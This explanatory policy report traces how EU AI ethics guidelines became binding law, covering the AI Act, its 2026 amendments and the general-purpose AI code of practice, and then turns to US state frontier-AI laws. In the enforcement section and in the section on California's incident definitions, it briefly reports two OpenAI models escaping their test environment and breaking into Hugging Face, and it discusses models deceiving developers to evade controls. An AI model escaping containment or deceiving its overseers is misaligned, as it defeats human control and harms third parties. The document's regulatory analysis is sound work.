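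Accountability was narrowed more than human oversight, although both are binding for high-risk systems. The guidelines said that auditors should be able to examine important systems. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, however, the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring tool checks its own compliance. Outside bodies mainly examine some biometric systems, and products that already needed an external check.

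The guidelines asked for an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before development began, and a narrower version of this became binding. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty. Parliament added one in 2023 for nearly all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final Article 27 limits it to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Article 27 also places the duty on the organisation that buys the finished product, so the assessment no longer has to happen before development.

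### Parliament's general principles and Recital 27

In June 2023 Parliament tried to keep the guidelines' original breadth. Article 4a of its negotiating text would have required everyone the law covered to "make their best efforts" to follow six general principles when developing or using any AI system. These principles were all of the guidelines' requirements except accountability.

Parliament then heavily qualified the duty. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would satisfy the principles by meeting the specific requirements for those systems. For other systems, companies could apply the principles through technical standards or voluntary codes, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". It is unclear how much of the duty remained. A regulator would probably have struggled, for example, to fine the maker of a spam filter for not using its best efforts to make the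 filter fair.

The article could still have had some effect. It would have required the Commission to build the principles into its requests for technical standards, and it would have given courts a binding text to use in cases lawmakers had not foreseen. General principles can also be enforced in EU law. Article 5 of the GDPR lists principles such as fairness and data minimisation, and breaching them can lead to the law's highest fines. But the GDPR's principles concern one activity, the processing of personal data, whereas Parliament's would have asked companies to develop AI "to benefit all human beings". The French vigilance law had already lost its fines because of similar vagueness.

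Negotiators for Parliament and the member states removed Article 4a, but its content reappeared in Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act. The recital keeps Parliament's definitions almost word for word but removes their binding force. Parliament's text said that AI systems "shall be developed and used as a tool that serves people", while the recital says that human oversight "means that AI systems are developed and used" as such a tool. The recital also lists seven principles but defines only six. The undefined one, accountability, was missing from Parliament's article, which suggests that the drafters restored its name from the guidelines and took the rest from Article 4a.

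Recital 27 describes the principles as non-binding. Designers should apply them "when possible", and the principles should "in any case" serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Nobody can sue over a breach of the recital, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear wording, so a court could consult it when deciding whether human oversight of a hiring tool was adequate.

Poe, writing about the 2021 proposal, worried that companies might have to carry out an ethical analysis on top of the legal one. The recital largely settles this, since ethics beyond the binding requirements in the articles is voluntary.

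### Environmental and societal well-being

The European Commission at first took the environmental part of the guidelines seriously, writing in its White Paper that AI's environmental impact "needs to be duly considered" throughout a system's life and across the supply chain, including the resources needed to train algorithms. But the White Paper's list of possible binding requirements did not include environmental impact.

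Parliament twice proposed environmental rules for high-risk AI. In October 2020 it sent the Commission a draft regulation under which national authorities would have assessed the environmental sustainability of high-risk AI. In 2023 it proposed that high-risk systems record their energy consumption and that deployers consider environmental harm in their impact assessments. None of these proposals survived in its original form. The final Act lists environmental protection among its purposes and requires the Commission to request standards on saving energy. It also requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy use, but it sets no limit on how much energy any system may consume.

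Most of the rest is in Article 95, under which the EU's AI Office and the member states are to "facilitate" voluntary codes of conduct for all AI systems. These codes may cover the EU's ethics guidelines, energy-efficient design, AI literacy, diverse development teams, and effects on vulnerable people. They should have clear objectives and performance indicators, which the 2019 guidelines lacked. But companies don't have to sign them, and the Act sets no penalty for breaking them. The Commission must evaluate how well the codes work by August 2028.

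The environmental part fared badly even though energy use is easier to measure than fairness or adequate human oversight, so vagueness cannot explain the result. The type of law probably matters more. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". Such laws suit harm that a particular product does to a particular person, but the emissions from training a model depend largely on the data centre and its electricity supply, and they harm everyone slightly. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive deals with some of this, also through disclosure, by requiring large data centres to report their energy use.

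Slightly more of the societal part became binding. The guidelines asked developers to consider effects on democracy, and the Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. The Act also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. It does not require developers to monitor the broader, long-term effects on society that Recital 27 mentions.

### The red lines

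The expert group's sharpest dispute was over uses of AI that should never be allowed. *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta's investigation based on interviews with members, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an AI developer at the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining these uses. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, AI systems that conceal that they are AI, and research on autonomous weapons.

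In its December 2018 draft, the group (AI HLEG) had already softened the "red lines" to "critical concerns". It warned that large-scale scoring of citizens endangers their freedom, but recorded that members did not agree on how serious any of the concerns were. The final guidelines dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the group's industry members. According to Klöver and Fanta, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby groups, and four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so this account comes from the side that wanted to keep the term.

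Metzinger slightly overstated when he said that the document contained no non-negotiable principles. He acknowledged in his own slides for the European Parliament (Metzinger, 2019) that, according to the text, some situations allow no ethically acceptable trade-off. Industry was also not responsible for every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, was cut to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed.

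In June 2019, two months after the guidelines, the same group recommended to the Commission a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the White Paper proposed only a "broad European debate" on when to permit remote identification, including face recognition. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained four prohibitions, and the final Article 5 had eight.

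The ban on social scoring is the red line that survived best. Article 5 bans the practice for companies as well as public authorities if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated part of life. The ban on face recognition is much narrower than the one Metzinger and Bergmann wanted. It covers only live identification by law enforcement in public places, with exceptions for finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police may still search recorded footage, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

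The AI Act addresses covert AI mainly through disclosure, as Article 50 requires chatbots to reveal that they are AI. Article 5 separately bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers partly restored coverage of long-term risks through the rules for general-purpose models, which they added after the release of ChatGPT.

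Article 5 also bans practices that were not on Metzinger's list. It forbids inferring emotions at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build databases, and using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, well before the high-risk duties.

### Did the guidelines delay the law?

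Metzinger accused industry of "ethics-washing", which his slides define as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He wrote in April 2019 that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on passages the group did not use, shared his disappointment. Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, made a related argument about technology policy in general. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* criticised the guidelines for defining trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust and then leaving out the law entirely.

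Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines appeared in April 2019. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause.

But that amounts to a few months, and it's not clear that a law would otherwise have come sooner. Smuha, who coordinated the expert group's work at the Commission, writes that no new regulation was planned when the group started. She says the Commission changed its mind because of the legal gaps the group identified, pressure from civil society and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Her former role gives her a reason to think well of the group, though the 2021 memorandum supports her on the law's content. While seeking the Commission presidency in July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen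 also promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She produced the White Paper in that time and the proposal more than a year later, so the consultation on the law took longer than the pause over the guidelines.

There is little evidence for the stronger criticism that industry weakened the law by weakening the guidelines. This criticism assumes that the guidelines supplied the law's content, but versions of several red lines removed from the guidelines came back in Article 5, and environmental well-being did not become a duty despite its full place in the guidelines. The guidelines clearly influenced the wording of the high-risk rules, but the Commission, Parliament and the member states made the important choices about what to ban and whom to bind.

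Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject, in a newspaper article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He wanted binding rules that had gone through a democratic process, which is roughly what the EU began to draft a year later.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to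 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The postponement also means that some systems may never have to comply. If a provider lawfully puts a model of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would have applied to it under the original timetable. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

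The amendments also weakened the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The guidelines had encouraged basic AI literacy across society, and Parliament added an article on it in 2023. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any individual a particular level.

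*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide that shares the law's name, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That exaggerates the difference, since "to their best extent" already made it a duty of effort. The new wording removes the target for that effort. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough and whether the company had done its best to get them there. Under the new wording, a company that offers a suitable training course has probably complied even if its staff learn little from it. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty on companies altogether, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form.

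Other changes narrow the high-risk rules. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission can also waive individual duties for some other products, such as toys and medical devices, where their own safety laws protect people at least as well.

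By contrast, since 2 December 2026 Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Users breach the bans only if they set out to make the material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal or among the red lines of 2019. Parliament and the member states added them in response to the spread of "nudification" apps. Companies that breach them face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

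The amendments also make the guidelines' fairness requirement easier to meet. Testing for discrimination often requires data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems where strictly necessary, but it does not require anyone to look for bias.

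The Council of the European Union officially justifies the postponement in the recitals of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to the recitals, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more costly than expected. This argument is reasonable because Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and companies have to guess what that means until there is an official standard they can follow to be presumed compliant. Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

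The Act already provided for late standards, which weakens the argument. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. Using this power might have been slow and unpopular with industry, but it would have kept closer to the original dates. Delay was easier, but companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from it.

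The amendments therefore fix some problems and weaken some requirements. The new dates fix a real problem caused by missing standards, but they also exempt more systems. The literacy change weakens a requirement, and missing standards don't explain it. The recitals justify it by the burden on smaller firms. The narrower definition of a safety component is harder to classify. It excludes products that probably should never have counted as high-risk, but it also leaves the provider to state what its system is for.

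Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged for listed uses, so they still contain the parts of the guidelines that had been written into them. Lawmakers cut the due diligence directive far more before it took effect, removing most of the companies it was meant to cover. But the high-risk duties have already been postponed once, and if the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement.

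## Why did the EU write a voluntary code after passing its law?

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the EU started with voluntary guidelines and turned parts of them into binding articles. For general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, the law came first. The AI Act set out their developers' duties in June 2024, and the voluntary code that explains how to meet them followed in July 2025.

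The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. About eighteen models were above that threshold in May 2026, according to figures in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run, who should run them or how much risk is too much.

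The Act has gaps partly because lawmakers added its rules on general-purpose AI models late, when nobody had settled how to test such models. The Act also relies on European standards bodies for technical detail, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, and their standards take years to write. Article 56 therefore provided for a code of practice, which companies can rely on until an official standard exists.

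Deferring the details to a code also made the Act easier to agree on. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose AI models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties, while Parliament wanted binding duties. The Act included binding duties but left what they required in practice to be settled later. The Commission could write the rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so companies had some reason to help finish one.

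### What signing involves

Independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter sets out a routine for each new top model. The company must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy. Before release, the company tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again.

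The company must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the day of release, though the office can allow a company acting in good faith a delay of 15 business days. The company must also report serious incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

As in California, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the code demands more of those criteria, which must include measurable risk tiers and cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also often use "state-of-the-art" methods. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code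 settles what makes a practice state of the art.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's act is stricter because it requires publication of the framework.

In return for signing, companies get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. But the code does not provide a safe harbour like the one in Texas, because its safety chapter states that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

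A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes, can show how it meets them in other ways, which the Act calls "alternative adequate means". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

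The European Commission has also begun to publish interpretations of the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with EU statutes, and ends with a checklist for companies. Such guidance makes the duties more precise without a new vote in Parliament.

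### What changed between the drafts

The drafters published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text. Some provisions became weaker, and a few survived strong opposition.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | First draft: "sufficient independent expert testing" | Required, with two exceptions |
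| Near misses | Third draft: companies report them | Companies include them only where they may be connected to a serious incident |
| Early assessment of each model's risks and planned safeguards | Third draft: due four weeks after notifying the Commission | Dropped; companies assess their general framework instead |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Third draft: a separate commitment not to retaliate | An example of a "healthy risk culture" |
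| Harmful manipulation | Third draft: a risk that every signatory must assess | Unchanged |

The third draft dropped the performance indicators, and the final text cut the 16 safety commitments to ten, partly by merging them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted" since the first draft and objected to the shorter list of risks and the weaker protection for whistleblowers. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but in the final text discrimination is only one of many examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks.

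Whistleblowers kept some protection because a separate EU directive covers people who report breaches of the Act. The code's drafters still saw gaps in that protection and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since done.

The requirement for outside evaluation weakened unevenly across drafts. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a sentence from the first draft that names the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers and includes no exemption. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised the third draft for making it harder for companies to excuse themselves, so the second had apparently given them more room to do so. The final chapter requires independent evaluators but excuses a company in two situations.

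The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Companies build flagship models to score higher, so a new flagship will usually fail the benchmark test, and the exception mostly helps smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can use the exception for Sonnet.

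But the reference model does not need to have had an outside evaluation either. A company can use any model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, if it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with one of its own from early 2025 that no outsider had tested. It must justify the comparison to the AI Office, so the safeguard depends on whether the office checks the justification.

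The second exception applies when a company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The think tank interface had proposed allowing only this exception, after a four-week search, because it thought a firm requirement would encourage new evaluation organisations to form. The final version weakens that incentive slightly, since demand for evaluators now comes mainly from flagship models.

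The chapter is stronger on access for outside evaluators, who often get only limited access to the models they test. Signatories must give them adequate time, computing power and information, and, where appropriate, versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

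### Did the code go beyond the law?

Industry mainly objected that the code was meant to explain the Act but had added duties to it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for outside assessment to be optional. It cited Recital 114, which lets companies choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The paper also argued that there were few qualified assessors and no agreed way to judge them, so requiring outside assessment would use up scarce safety staff for little benefit.

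The paper suggested encouraging outside assessment only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess it and a qualified assessor was available. The final exceptions resemble the first and last conditions. The drafters rejected the condition about expertise, which mattered most, because nearly every leading developer could claim to have enough of its own.

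Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to find it safe, and more in-house expertise doesn't remove that reason. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for the second exception than for making the whole requirement optional, since few people will set up evaluation firms if nobody has to hire them.

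Industry had the better legal case, since a voluntary code cannot add a duty to the Act. But the code is one accepted way to comply, and it can include more than the legal minimum as long as companies are free to comply another way. That freedom depends on how the AI Office treats companies that do. Industry's complaint would be much weaker if the office accepted good internal testing from a non-signatory. If it treated the code as the only acceptable way to comply, outside evaluation would in effect become compulsory, though lawmakers never voted for it.

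### How much was already industry practice?

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the code's third draft with what companies had already said they did. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety commitments, the researchers searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The documents were mainly safety frameworks and the reports companies publish with new models. For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

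CSIS reads this as a great deal of alignment between the code and industry practice. The finding weakens the claim that the drafters invented their requirements. Although the code came after the law, much of its content came from earlier company policies and from pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

The study is weaker evidence that companies already met the code's requirements. A passage can be relevant to a measure without promising everything in it, and the study covered what companies wrote, not what they did. Five out of more than a dozen companies is also a minority. The researchers said their comparison did not indicate legal compliance. The study shows most of the measures had precedents, but a company that signed could still have had to change a lot.

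### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller companies without a model in the systemic-risk group, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters say they wrote that chapter for only about five to fifteen companies.

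Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. When it signed, it complained that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The industry paper makes much the same argument.

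These decisions don't suggest that safety rules were the main obstacle. The safety chapter has the code's most demanding requirements, yet it was the only part that xAI accepted. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) nevertheless compares the code's rule on outside evaluators with the practices of all three and of five American companies.

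### Enforcement since August 2026

The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not change that date. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix problems and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

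Models already on sale before August 2025 have another year, until August 2027, before the Commission can enforce the Act against them, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Until then, a company can still use one of these models as its reference under the exception for similarly safe models.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the drafters of the code had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. The need for staff became more obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from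 a company blog post. As a signatory to the code, OpenAI had five days to report the break-in after learning of its models' involvement, if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests are the mildest of its new powers. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

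Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission could fine a company for poor testing only under the Act. It could not fine a signatory simply for releasing a model without an outside evaluation. It would have to show that the company had failed to evaluate the model properly under Article 55, and the company could answer that Recital 114 allows internal testing.

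## Which frontier safety pledges became state law in the United States?

The EU's code of practice explains duties that the AI Act had already created. The United States has no comparable federal act, so the safety pledges that companies made in 2023 and 2024 had no basis in statute, and state legislatures took up the subject. Three states now have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a very different version of it in March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

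All three laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as many had already promised to do. Most of the other safety promises became requirements that the companies describe their practices. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, companies made eight commitments to the White House, the first of which was outside red-teaming. They also promised to report publicly on what each significant new model can and cannot do, invest in protecting unreleased model weights, and share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The other four commitments were to reward outsiders for finding flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems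 such as cancer and climate change.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul, and CSIS now counts 20 signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do.

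The Seoul promise to stop is the strongest commitment in either text, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. CSIS thinks the wording probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

Neither text mentions whistleblowers, compliance audits, shutdown mechanisms or penalties. Legislators added these, so California's first bill, SB 1047, is the best place to start tracing them. Some of the 2023 promises fell outside frontier safety law. For example, the promise to mark AI-generated content went into a separate 2024 California act, which requires large providers to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce.

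### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, lists SB 1047's main requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards and update the bill's scope.

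Several of these duties were stricter versions of the pledges. The Seoul signatories had promised to stop at thresholds they chose themselves, while under SB 1047 a court could have found a risk unreasonable regardless of the company's thresholds. The promise to invest in protecting model weights became a duty to have protections in place before training began. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Because the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been at least $10 million.

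Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. He argued that any law should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

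The objection about small models is reasonable, but SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year later, does little to address it. The law keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from its main duties. The objection about strict standards explains the new law better. Covering the wrong models does less harm when a law only requires companies to publish documents and follow them than when it can block a release.

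### The case for a disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which reported in June 2025. It recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on the report.

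The argument for disclosure starts from uncertainty. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules adopted too early may be useless or unnecessary, while rules adopted too late may not prevent the harm. Disclosure helps because companies know the most about their models' risks, and publishing their assessments gives everyone else better evidence. The Newsom group compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

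Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that developers with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law would stop any of them from gaining a competitive advantage by doing so. It also contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53's sponsors, quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), called its requirements "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

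Supporters reassured legislators that the act required no more than leading companies already did, but this also limits what it can achieve. The act can force other companies to catch up, but it can't make the leading ones safer than they had already chosen to be. It can also stop companies from quietly abandoning current practice, though only partially, since it lets a company weaken its framework.

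The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to disclosure, saying it could expose trade secrets and security information, although the act lets companies redact both. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. Newsom's expert group had also advised against thresholds based on developer size, but the legislature kept the revenue test.

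### What California cut before the vote

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025. The Assembly amended the bill substantially before passing it by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 5 September version, lists 13 amendments. The first removed independent audits. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

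The shutdown requirement disappeared in two steps over the course of a year. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. According to a California Legislature analysis, the 2 September version of SB 53 would only have required them to say whether they had this ability. The 5 September version contained neither duty. CSIS notes that the "kill switch" was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports criticism that it was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. But the 2 September version covered only models still under the developer's control, so feasibility doesn't explain why legislators removed the disclosure duty too.

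The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The act counts theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count only under the deception clause. California has mostly left out near misses, which are useful to regulators because they come before the harm.

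The 2023 pledge promised outside testing only for public releases. SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the summaries are confidential.

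### New York replaced its own bill

New York's legislature was working on a stricter bill at the same time. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required yearly audits, protected whistleblowers, including contractors, and banned deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The version the legislature passed in June dropped the audits and the whistleblower section but kept the ban. The New York State Senate's final print set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

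Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The term "unreasonable risk" is familiar from negligence law, where courts apply it after an accident, but it would have given little guidance to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The amendments removed the ban, though New York could have answered the objection by defining the term or giving a regulator the power to define it.

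The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier text with one that largely follows California's but keeps a few stricter features. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters on California's list, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the department can write further rules. That power could matter more than the wording, because California gave no agency the power to make its framework requirements stricter.

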